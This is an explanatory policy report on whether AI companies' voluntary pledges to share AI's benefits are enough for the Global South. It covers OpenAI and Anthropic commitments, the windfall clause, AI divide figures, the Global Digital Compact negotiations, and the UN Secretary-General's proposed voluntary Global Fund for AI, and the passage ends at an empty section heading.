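# The UN and the Global South on whether AI leaders' promises to share the benefits suffice

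## What AI companies promise to share, and how unequal the starting point is

Benefit-sharing in artificial intelligence (AI) means passing on its gains to other countries as money, access, technology or skills. The leading AI companies have promised for years that everyone will gain from their work, and the United States and China, home to almost all of them, have made their own offers. UN bodies and many governments of the Global South say voluntary sharing is not enough. They ask for financing, access to technology and a share in decisions, and the UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for basic capacity in the countries that have least. "Global South" is a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, whose governments do not all agree.

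If a few companies and two states lead in AI, is their promise that everyone will benefit enough for the rest of the world? The answer to this disputed question depends partly on what the leaders have promised and partly on how well other countries could manage if the promises failed.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made the broadest promise. Its mission, according to its charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The company defines such intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise includes no amount or date, so a farmer in Malawi could not tell whether the benefit had arrived. OpenAI adds that it will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others to reach the same outcome, which makes failure even harder to identify.

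OpenAI can also rewrite its promises, and has done so without giving a vote to the countries it says it will benefit. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," the company wrote in 2018. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, but humanity cannot go to court to enforce this one. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals, here's what's changing* (2026) compares the 2018 text with the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026. The company kept the line about all of humanity, but gave less emphasis to general intelligence and more to society's need to contend with each new level of capability. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company.

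The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with the same stated purpose as OpenAI, has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to life sciences and to "AI resilience", which it describes as practical work on maximising AI's benefits and minimising its risks. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor (2026), attributed its access to significant resources to the company's recapitalisation in the autumn of 2025. Both programmes are organised by problem rather than by country. A new treatment could help patients in any country whose health system can deliver it.

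OpenAI's country programmes are closer to trade. In May 2025 the company launched OpenAI for Countries, offering to help governments build domestic data centres and to adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services. Partner governments would also put in their own money, so a government without capital has little to offer.

The founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have promised to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders held about $99 billion in stock at the latest private price when the company filed to go public in October 2026. Four weeks later, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the pledge at $112 billion. Because the pledge is a fixed share of the founders' stock, its value rose with the stock price and would shrink if the price fell.

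In the filing, Anthropic calls the pledge voluntary and revocable, so a founder who backed out would owe nobody anything. The headline terms also don't name a recipient country or a deadline. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that the company has created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale, and that the founders can donate their equity while keeping their joint majority vote on most matters.

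The companies' joint pledges that bear most directly on developing countries date from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments there on 19 February, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the signatories as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, together with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The firms agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve how they test those systems across languages and cultures. India's IT ministry hopes the usage data will help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging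 AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

Unlike the grander promises, these commitments have a deadline, with the usage data due by the next AI summit. In *The Big Picture*, its review of the meeting, the consultancy The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, in which firms describe their own practices. The signatories have agreed to share information, but the pact does not commit them to provide money or computing power. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes that the pact is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would risk little beyond embarrassment.

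### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed a tighter design in which AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extreme profits they might earn. It defines extreme profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company owes nothing on profits below a threshold, and above it owes a share that rises in steps, much like an income tax.

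Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a clause takes 20% of any profit above 1% of that output, or $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe $60 billion, which is 20% of the $300 billion above the threshold. A company with a profit of $100 billion, which is huge by ordinary standards, would owe nothing.

A company that signs before the profits arrive can expect to give up little, because it will probably never reach the threshold, and it gains goodwill immediately. Once the profits have arrived, signing would cost it tens of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore wanted a legally binding contract, and argued that American corporate law would allow directors to sign one.

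No AI company is publicly known to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, before the cap had produced a payment. A contract with outside parties would have been harder to undo. Even with a windfall clause, someone would still have to decide who receives the money, and a country that lacks electricity, teachers and data today would get nothing until a company became rich on a scale that none has yet reached.

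### The AI divide in figures

How much the promises matter to a country depends on what it can do without them. The AI divide is the gap between countries in the ability to use, build and govern AI. The fullest recent account of it comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that reports evidence to UN member states. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the Panel reported that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% in China, leaving 10% for all other countries combined. That 10% includes Europe, Japan and South Korea, so the Global South outside China has less, possibly much less.

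These figures show where machines are located. A researcher in Nairobi can rent time on a machine in Virginia, but its owner can end that access. Production of finished systems is similarly concentrated. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of the total. As the Scientific Panel observed, those firms therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, whatever their governments may have told the UN.

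Spending is widening the gap. The Panel projected that five American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) would invest about $770 billion in 2026, up from roughly $150 billion in 2023. At its November value, the Anthropic founders' entire pledge would cover less than two months of the projected 2026 spending. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that many developing countries "receive just a trickle" of private AI investment, in a speech quoted in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026). He also said that a third of humanity remains offline, while the Panel puts the figure at a quarter.

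Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The Scientific Panel also cited a UN Trade and Development finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before.

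Language creates another divide, which cheaper access would not close. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test models in a small fraction of them. In November 2026 the Panel followed its report with a brief on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping a country acquire the skills, institutions, data and equipment to do something itself. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the experts found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. In some of these languages, users can also get round a model's safety protections more easily. A health ministry that works in one of them could therefore receive the same chatbot as a ministry in London, on the same terms, and still have a worse and less safe product.

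The brief also has better news for poorer countries, which can build AI capacity without training a frontier model. Governments can instead use existing systems or adapt openly available ones, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports. The Panel judged that countries can build a useful language model for a modest sum from an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It also found that investment is scarcest in data, the layer that countries can reuse most. More than 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion.

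How much a country can do with an AI tool depends on the services available alongside it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and the Scientific Panel attributed the benefit partly to an existing care network that ensured patients were then treated. In a district without eye clinics, the same software would still diagnose people, but few would be treated. Companies that promise access are therefore offering only part of what countries need, and often the part that costs the companies least.

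The gap in protection may be the starkest. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which deal with events such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, took these figures from the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The raw ratio of 83 to one somewhat overstates the difference, because the World Bank's classification has more than three times as many high-income economies as low-income ones. Per country, the ratio is nearer 25 to one. Even if no low-income country has more than one team, most have none.

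### Why a sincere promise may fail

An AI company can sincerely promise to share the benefits and still have less reason to keep that promise later, because its position may change. Today it needs other countries for customers, data, data centre sites and political goodwill. If its systems come to do most valuable work, it may need some of these much less, while investors and its home government press harder for their share. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent, because keeping it looks best when the company makes it but not when the time comes to share. New managers may feel even less committed to it.

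AI companies have a commercial reason to keep access open, since cutting off billions of potential customers would hand them to competitors. The Scientific Panel similarly wrote that wider access to computing power would open new markets for suppliers. This self-interest could well keep ordinary chatbots available almost everywhere. It is a weaker reason to serve the poorest countries, which have the least to spend. It also does less to keep the most powerful systems available. The Panel expected national security to restrict access to those systems, and a company's promises cannot override its government's powers.

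Access to AI can be withdrawn or withheld for good reasons as well as bad ones. In April 2026 developers found that new models, among them Anthropic's Mythos, could discover serious flaws in widely used software, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that was 27 years old. Attackers could use the same ability, so the developers gave the models only to selected organisations and launch partners. That choice was defensible, and even outsiders gained from it, since a repair to common software protects everyone who installs it. But the developers decided whom to include, and a country with no response team had no right to be among them.

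The Panel called the general danger the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", where compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI. Open-weight models partly protect users from this danger. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and cannot take back a copy once someone has downloaded it. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep its patients' data there. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither see misuse nor stop it. Downloading one model also doesn't entitle users to the next, which the developer may keep closed.

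### Five questions for any offer

Many developing countries have in mind an institutional guarantee instead, which is a sharing arrangement that the giver cannot change or end alone because an institution fixes the rules, the payments or the votes. Most real offers fall between a bare promise and such a guarantee. The following five questions, based on the ways promises can fail, help to place them. Neither the UN nor any company has adopted these questions.

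1. **Is the amount or access fixed in advance?** A sum, a formula or a stated quantity of computing time would count. An aspiration would not.
2. **Is the giver legally bound?** Someone must be able to enforce the commitment, and have standing to do so.
3. **Do recipients share in decisions?** A vote on how to spend the money counts for more than an invitation to comment.
4. **Can the giver withdraw alone?** This differs from being legally bound, since a perfectly valid contract may let the giver leave at a month's notice.
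5. **Does anyone independent check delivery?** A company's report on itself is useful evidence, but it leaves the company to decide what to measure.

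## 2023 to September 2024: the UN proposes a fund and governments make it voluntary

On 19 September 2024, a UN body of experts recommended a global fund to help countries share AI. On 22 September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology. In its AI chapter, *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the experts' proposal into account. Unlike the experts, some of these governments would have had to pay for the fund as donors.

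### What the Advisory Body found

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) on 26 October 2023, for 12 months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity, so their report doesn't bind any government or employer, including Google, whose James Manyika co-chaired the group, and OpenAI, where Mira Murati was then chief technology officer. The report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

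In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Advisory Body described gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To measure representation, it counted the countries that had joined each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. The sample included the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 had joined none of the seven.

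The regional figures add up to the same total of 118: 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one in Eastern Europe and none in the Western group. The UN repeated the number in its press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), and added that only seven countries had joined every initiative. This second finding is less informative, because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by the ministers of the G7, which has seven member countries. The figure of 118 does not depend on including that statement, but it leaves out regional schemes and is based on endorsements, which are a rough guide to influence.

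The coordination gap is the risk that separate initiatives will produce incompatible rules. The UN also has this problem internally. The Advisory Body listed 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents written specifically about AI, none of them binding. It used "implementation gap" to mean commitments without the means to carry them out, and its examples included the lack of any dedicated fund for AI capacity-building.

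The table sets its seven recommendations beside what governments agreed in the Compact.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Counterpart in the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Report yearly on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | A commitment to create one |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Let governments and others compare approaches twice a year | A commitment to start one |
| 3. Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find gaps | A call on standards bodies to collaborate |
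| 4. Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, compute and data | Encouragement of partnerships and use of existing UN schemes |
| 5. Global fund for AI | Pay for basic AI capacity | A request for voluntary financing options |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Agree principles for the data used to train AI | A working group on data governance in general |
| 7. AI office | Support the other six from within the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal on a digital technology office |

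Governments committed most firmly to the panel and the dialogue, which produce evidence and meetings, and were vaguer about the recommendations that would transfer resources.

### A floor under the AI divide

The Advisory Body grouped the network, the Fund and the data framework under the heading "common benefits". The capacity development network would connect training centres affiliated with the UN, ideally with one or two in each region. Researchers and social entrepreneurs could use the centres' computing power and data for local projects, and test their systems in controlled environments called sandboxes. The network would also train public officials, put courses online and pay for promising people to spend time at universities or technology companies.

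The Fund would provide much of the money for this. The Advisory Body wanted it to pay for:

- shared computing power for developers whose countries lack it or cannot afford it;
- tools for testing models and managing data safely;
- governance and safety methods that any country could use;
- data sets, and research on combining them with models for development projects;
- a public store of models and data.

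One example was a small or medium-sized model that trains farmers in their own language. Developers would take turns using the shared machines and pay reasonable fees towards their upkeep. Companies could contribute staff time, computing power and models as well as cash.

The Advisory Body said the Fund would "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving countries enough capacity to understand what AI could do for them, adapt or build models for local needs and join international projects. It acknowledged that the Fund would not guarantee the most advanced computing power, which even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain. A country could therefore reach this minimum and still fall further behind the leaders each year.

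Even a floor might make a big difference. In August 2024 the Advisory Body surveyed about 120 experts on when AI would probably have a major positive impact on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. For richer countries, 46% expected this within three years, compared with 21% for poorer countries. About four in ten thought poorer countries would wait at least ten years. These are opinions, and AI has advanced quickly since. But the experts attributed much of the difference to a lack of infrastructure, skills, data and computing power, which a fund can help pay for.

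An independent board would run the Fund, with members from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. The Advisory Body did not say how many seats recipient countries would have, or whether donors could outvote them. It proposed that the Fund monitor its own impact independently. On the five questions for judging an offer, the plan does reasonably well on checking delivery, but it is unclear whether decisions would be shared. It does poorly on withdrawal, because contributors could stop giving.

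The data framework would have cost less and addressed a different problem. In health care, about half of the leading data sets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America, so a model trained on them may have little information about patients elsewhere. The Advisory Body proposed common standards for recording where training data comes from, along with model contracts and data trusts, in which trustees control access on behalf of the people who supplied the data. None of this had to be binding law, and the framework would create no new rights over data. It could help countries with useful records get better terms for them, but it would not require companies to share their own data.

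### Why a new fund, and why no agency

The Advisory Body examined two existing UN funds and found that neither had both the scale and the mandate to pay for AI, which it thought would take $350 million to $1 billion a year. The Joint SDG Fund, which supports all the development goals, had given UN bodies $223 million since 2017. It doesn't finance governments directly or pay for projects that cross borders, and its digital stream had supported only one project, worth $250,000. The World Bank's Digital Development Partnership was far larger, with $10.7 billion invested in more than 80 countries by the end of 2022, but it concentrated on broadband, digital public services and data.

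The case against the World Bank's programme is the weaker of the two, since the Bank's owners could widen the programme's mandate more easily than build a new institution. Private donors had given the Joint SDG Fund $83,155 in total since 2017, according to its accounts, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. AI companies may be more generous, particularly with computing time, but anyone designing a new fund to rely on them would need some reason to expect that.

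Guterres had also asked the Advisory Body to consider an international AI agency, but it decided against recommending one for now. In its consultations it found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members kept the option open in case developers produced uncontrollable systems, or systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state.

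That decision also affected benefit-sharing. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's bargain, states accept safeguards on their nuclear programmes in exchange for help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, so poorer countries have something to trade. The Advisory Body doubted that this bargain would work for AI, because nuclear weapons require rare materials and are hard to hide, while AI is spread across industry and its military uses may be cheap and easy to conceal. That is a fair objection to copying the agency, but without a similar bargain, the Fund had to rely on appeals to fairness and to donors' long-term interests.

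### Two resolutions from two rivals

The General Assembly had already adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States led the first (78/265), in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It calls on governments to help developing countries gain fair access to AI's benefits, and ties that help to safeguards and human rights. China led the second (78/311), in July. It deals entirely with capacity-building, encourages cooperation on skills, research and infrastructure, and calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI.

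The United States and China, which sponsored the two resolutions, could each support sharing in a form that suited them. The United States wanted other countries to adopt its idea of trustworthy AI, and China, which faced American export controls on advanced chips, had reason to object to discrimination. The Advisory Body took the resolutions as a sign that leading AI nations accepted the need for wider representation, but neither resolution commits a government to pay a stated sum.

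### How the Fund left the Compact

Before the Compact was drafted, the Group of 77 and China (G77), the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, asked for capacity-building and transfers of technology and knowledge. It wanted measurable commitments and UN monitoring of whether the help, including the finance, arrived.

The two diplomats who ran the talks, Chola Milambo of Zambia and Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden, offered much of this in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* (2024) of 1 April. Under the draft, governments would have asked the Secretary-General to establish a global fund for AI and other emerging technologies, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. The fund would have paid for data sets, computing capacity and training. The G77 welcomed the draft's measurable commitments and concrete deliverables.

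This first draft already made contributions from governments, companies and philanthropists voluntary, so negotiators never had a compulsory levy to weaken. The fund would have operated under the Secretary-General's authority, without the independent board that the Advisory Body later proposed. Over the next three months, negotiators removed the sum, the launch date and then the fund itself.

The first revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact rev. 1* (2024), kept the $100 million. The next day, in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), the G77 praised the shorter text and promised compromise and flexibility. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact rev. 2* (2024), out by 26 June, kept the fund but dropped the sum and the launch date, as Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* noted at the time. The Secretary-General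 would instead consult possible contributors and report on progress within 12 months.

On 11 July, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) dropped the fund and only invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". Rev. 2 had encouraged "public and private investment" in AI capacity, but under rev. 3 the money was to come "particularly" from the private sector and philanthropy.

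Milambo and Eneström put rev. 3 through a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a government objects by a deadline. Many objected. Global Radar's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) lists the European Union, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among them. Likely donors and likely recipients rejected the same draft, so the objections don't reveal who had opposed the fund. The change of wording suggests it was governments that expected to pay, but this is an inference. Outsiders had little chance to find out who had opposed the fund at the time. In the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), campaigners complained on 19 July that the UN had published the earlier drafts but not rev. 3. In August the South Centre (2024), a think tank that developing countries run together, was still arguing that AI capacity-building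 should stay in the text.

The adopted clause was slightly stronger than an earlier draft. The invitation to the Secretary-General became a request, and the Advisory Body's Fund returned as a recommendation for him to take into account. But governments also inserted the word "voluntary". Euronews (2024) overstated the clause when it reported that the Compact called on governments and companies to contribute to a global AI fund. Governments had asked only for options, all of which they could reject.

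Developing countries had mixed results on technology transfer. The zero draft included an unqualified commitment to promote it. The adopted *Global Digital Compact* limits this commitment to transfers "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can refuse. Another passage in the zero draft described transfers as both voluntary and on mutually agreed terms, and the final text dropped "voluntary". That deletion makes little practical difference, because a transfer that needs the owner's agreement is still voluntary.

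The text also lost two other references that suggested support was an entitlement. The zero draft's AI chapter mentioned benefit-sharing twice, but the term was gone from that chapter by rev. 1. The opening of rev. 2 referred to adequate and predictable means for carrying out the agreement, a line missing from the adopted opening. A ministry needs predictable funding to pay engineers every month and can't safely hire them on the strength of a single donation.

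The G77 also gained some principles that were not in the zero draft. Governments agreed to tackle concentrations of technological capacity and market power, and to aim for a fair distribution of the benefits of digital cooperation. They also promised partnerships to provide developing countries with finance, skills and technology. Poorer countries can cite these principles in later negotiations, but a government that declined to pay would not breach the Compact.

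### The case for the weaker text

Supporters of the final version can reply that a stronger one might never have passed. In *Global Digital Compact*, the UN envoy Gill (2024) called it the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of AI. He had an interest in its success because he had served on the Advisory Body. But in *A new era in digital governance*, Wainaina and Marani (2024) of New York University also judged the final version a significant step forward.

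At the summit, Russia tried to amend the wider Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is an annex, to protect states' domestic affairs from UN intervention. The Republic of Congo, on behalf of African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. These governments helped save the agreement even though it had dropped their fund, which suggests that they thought the rest was worth having. The agreement still included seats at a UN dialogue on AI for the 118 countries absent from the earlier initiatives.

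A fund without willing donors would also have done little. If governments had created one in 2024 and it had attracted as little private money as the Joint SDG Fund, critics could have cited it as proof that the idea had failed. By asking the Secretary-General for options first, governments gave him time to look for contributors.

The delay also made it harder to hold donors to account. If a fund has a $100 million target and a launch date, missing either is a public failure that its donors have to explain. Because governments declined to set a target, donors had no shortfall to explain. The Compact asked for the Secretary-General's options during the Assembly's 79th session, which ran until September 2025.

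## 2025 to February 2026: what the Fund would cost and who would pay

Guterres delivered his financing options in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He put the initial cost of the Global Fund for AI at $1 billion to $3 billion. Governments had asked him for voluntary options, and for the Fund itself he proposed only voluntary donations and loans.

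### Five tiers of AI maturity

Guterres divided countries into five tiers by what they can already do with AI, because this affects who will lend to or invest in them.

| Tier | What countries typically have | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0. AI nascent | Unreliable power and internet, very few experts, usually no AI strategy | Their own budgets, aid and philanthropy |
| 1. AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or ministries, and a few pilot projects | Their own budgets, aid and philanthropy |
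| 2. AI ready | National data centres, new AI firms and a strategy in use | Development banks and some patient investors, alongside philanthropy |
| 3. AI-enabled | AI in wide use, a skilled workforce and advanced cloud services | A similar mix, with more scope for private money |
| 4. AI developers | The capacity to train large models of their own | Mainly private investors and lenders |

He did not publish a list of the countries in each tier, but he expected the bottom two to consist mostly of least developed countries (the UN's category for the poorest and most fragile economies), landlocked developing countries and small island states. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members.

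For countries in tier 0, Guterres defined a "minimum irreducible capacity", the least they need to begin using AI on their own terms. It consists of some skilled people, computing power, data, ready-made models, a national strategy and links to other countries. A country can use modest local machines and rent cloud services for the rest of its computing. A ministry with this capacity could test a crop-disease tool on local farms before buying it, and its regulators would know enough to write sensible rules.

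Guterres expected this minimum to be similar in size in every country at first. That is plausible for a small computing centre but less so for skills training. Ethiopia has more than 100 million people and Tuvalu about 10,000, so a programme just large enough to train every official in Tuvalu would reach only a tiny share of Ethiopia's.

The tiers provide the economic case for a fund. Private investors already pay for AI where they expect a return, but in tier 0 the likely return is too low for the risk. To start at all, these countries need someone to give them money or spend it on their behalf.

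### Africa's $60 billion fund

By mid-2025 governments had announced much larger sums than Guterres was asking for. The European Union had launched €200 billion of investment in AI, and African leaders had promised a $60 billion fund for their continent. But Guterres found that several announcements named no source of funds, and that much of the money was for one country or region. He warned that even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, the announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, including ten least developed countries.

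His assumption about Africa was generous. At a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025, 52 African states signed a declaration that the African fund "will be established". *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by AI Expo Africa, mentions public, private and philanthropic capital but no contributors or date. Nine months later the fund still existed largely on paper, with no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). More than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, which left many of the signatories with little to contribute.

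The body meant to oversee the money has progressed faster. Smart Africa, an alliance whose board includes 42 African heads of state, set up the Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) reports that the Council had six working groups by December 2026, including one on investment. But nobody appears to have announced a contribution to the $60 billion.

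Others have since started smaller schemes. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched an initiative to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). Mobilising money means attracting it from others, often as loans or private investment, so the two institutions have not promised to spend $10 billion themselves. In October their officials were still meeting to move the scheme "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion African fund, according to Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund* (2026). He had more reason to do so because the Kigali money had not arrived.

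### How the Fund would work

The Fund would pool contributions from governments, philanthropists and companies, and start with countries in tiers 0 and 1. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and other interested parties would guide its operations, and independent technical panels would assess each investment. An advisory group would let smaller donors and civil society comment, and was also meant to stop commercial interests from dominating.

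Like the Advisory Body, Guterres did not say how many seats the recipients would have. His rules on openness are firmer and would require the Fund to publish its contributions and decisions, report on its results every year and let independent evaluators follow its work as it happened. But its financial reports would show only overall spending, so a citizen could learn that the Fund had approved a computing centre in her country but not what it cost.

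Guterres thought the Fund could move a first group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over four years, that is $250 million to $750 million a year, broadly in line with the Advisory Body's earlier estimate of $350 million to $1 billion a year. The Fund would close once it had met its goals.

The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable. If the Fund divided $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year for four years. The lower figure of $1 billion would give each about $11 million in total. In practice some would get more, because the Fund would start with the countries most in need, and the 92 include wealthy Singapore, which the UN counts as a small island developing state. With $8 million a year, a government could train staff, rent computing time and pay people to collect data in local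 languages, but not build a large data centre. It would need another source of money for salaries and cloud bills when the Fund closed.

### A few cents on every hundred dollars

Guterres wanted governments and philanthropists to provide the core funding. He also suggested that a consortium of major technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their "relevant technology transactions", or one to five cents on a $100 purchase. He argued that this could raise substantial sums while remaining almost imperceptible to customers and shareholders.

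Raising $3 billion at a rate of 0.05% would require $6 trillion of transactions. At 0.01%, it would require $30 trillion, a quarter of the $120 trillion world economy. Spreading the donations over four years would reduce these figures to $1.5 trillion and $7.5 trillion a year. Guterres did not say what counts as a relevant transaction, and whether a consortium could reach these totals depends heavily on that definition. A payment company handles far more money than it earns, while a firm that sells AI subscriptions may have little to count beyond its own revenue.

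The cost to companies may also be more noticeable than he suggested. At the higher rate, a platform that keeps 2% of its sales as profit would lose a fortieth of that profit. If a rival stayed out of the consortium, shareholders might well ask why their company was paying.

One of Guterres's precedents was the airline ticket charge behind Unitaid, an agency that pays for work against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The charge has raised just over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that rate, the Fund would need about 23 years to raise $3 billion. Governments imposed the charge on passengers as a tax, so it is better evidence for a compulsory levy than for a donation.

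The travel industry has tried the voluntary version too. From 2010, a scheme called MassiveGood invited people booking trips to add a small donation for work against the same three diseases. One backer told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that they expected it to raise hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It raised about $300,000 in under two years and then closed. PhocusWire's *MassiveGood charity project axed* reported that only one in 100 customers at high-street travel agencies donated, giving $4 on average. Unitaid had put $22 million into developing the scheme, more than 70 times what travellers gave, according to TravelMole's *MassiveGood under massive attack by media*.

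MassiveGood had to persuade travellers one at a time, under a brand that few of them knew. Guterres would instead ask a small number of companies to decide once for all their transactions, which should make collection much easier. But the Fund would then depend on a few boards, any of which could refuse or later change its mind.

### Borrowing from the health funds

Guterres's main model for handing out the money was the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. That is close to $3 billion a year, about as much as he wanted for AI in total. The Global Fund's board includes donors, governments that receive its money and people affected by the diseases. He suggested that an AI fund could similarly have a board with "balanced representation", which would give recipients a stronger position than the vaguer steering committee in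 his main design.

The health fund also ties payments to results. Under the same rule, an AI fund might release a second grant only after a country had trained 200 officials or opened its computing centre. This protects donors from waste, but it could penalise the countries that most need help, because a ministry without engineers is more likely to miss its targets. Guterres also recommended ordinary grants for planned activities, which would give the poorest countries a steadier income.

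Vaccine bonds would bind donors more firmly. Under this scheme, governments make legally binding pledges to pay fixed sums over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, as treasury manager, sells investors bonds backed by the pledges, and the proceeds go immediately to Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccination in poorer countries. The donors' yearly payments then repay the investors. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

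If investors accepted 4% interest, bonds backed by donors' pledges of about $220 million a year for 20 years could raise $3 billion immediately. Donors would pay $4.4 billion in total, including $1.4 billion for having the money early. That makes sense for vaccines, since a child vaccinated this year may be protected for life. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so donors could still be paying for them long after they were scrapped. The bonds would suit power supplies, buildings and training better, although Guterres recommended them particularly for large infrastructure such as data centres.

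He listed AI bonds only among the "additional" options, outside the main plan for the Fund. His mandate does not fully explain that choice, because a government can voluntarily sign a pledge that then binds it. Of all the options in the United Nations report, the bonds come closest to an institutional guarantee, because a donor could not stop paying after an election.

Another option was to cancel a country's debt if it spent an equivalent sum on AI capacity. This would help a country that was repaying its loans, because the money would stay in the country. A country that had already stopped paying would gain much less, because it would have to find new money for AI in exchange for cancelling a debt it was not repaying.

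Guterres also wanted to match companies' in-kind contributions with countries' needs. Firms would offer computing time or training at cost, or below the market price, in exchange for access to new markets and "talent pools". Poorer countries might accept that exchange, but it could work against his hope that local AI capacity would limit the loss of skilled people, because an engineer who takes a company's courses may end up working for it abroad.

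### Is a voluntary fund any better than a promise?

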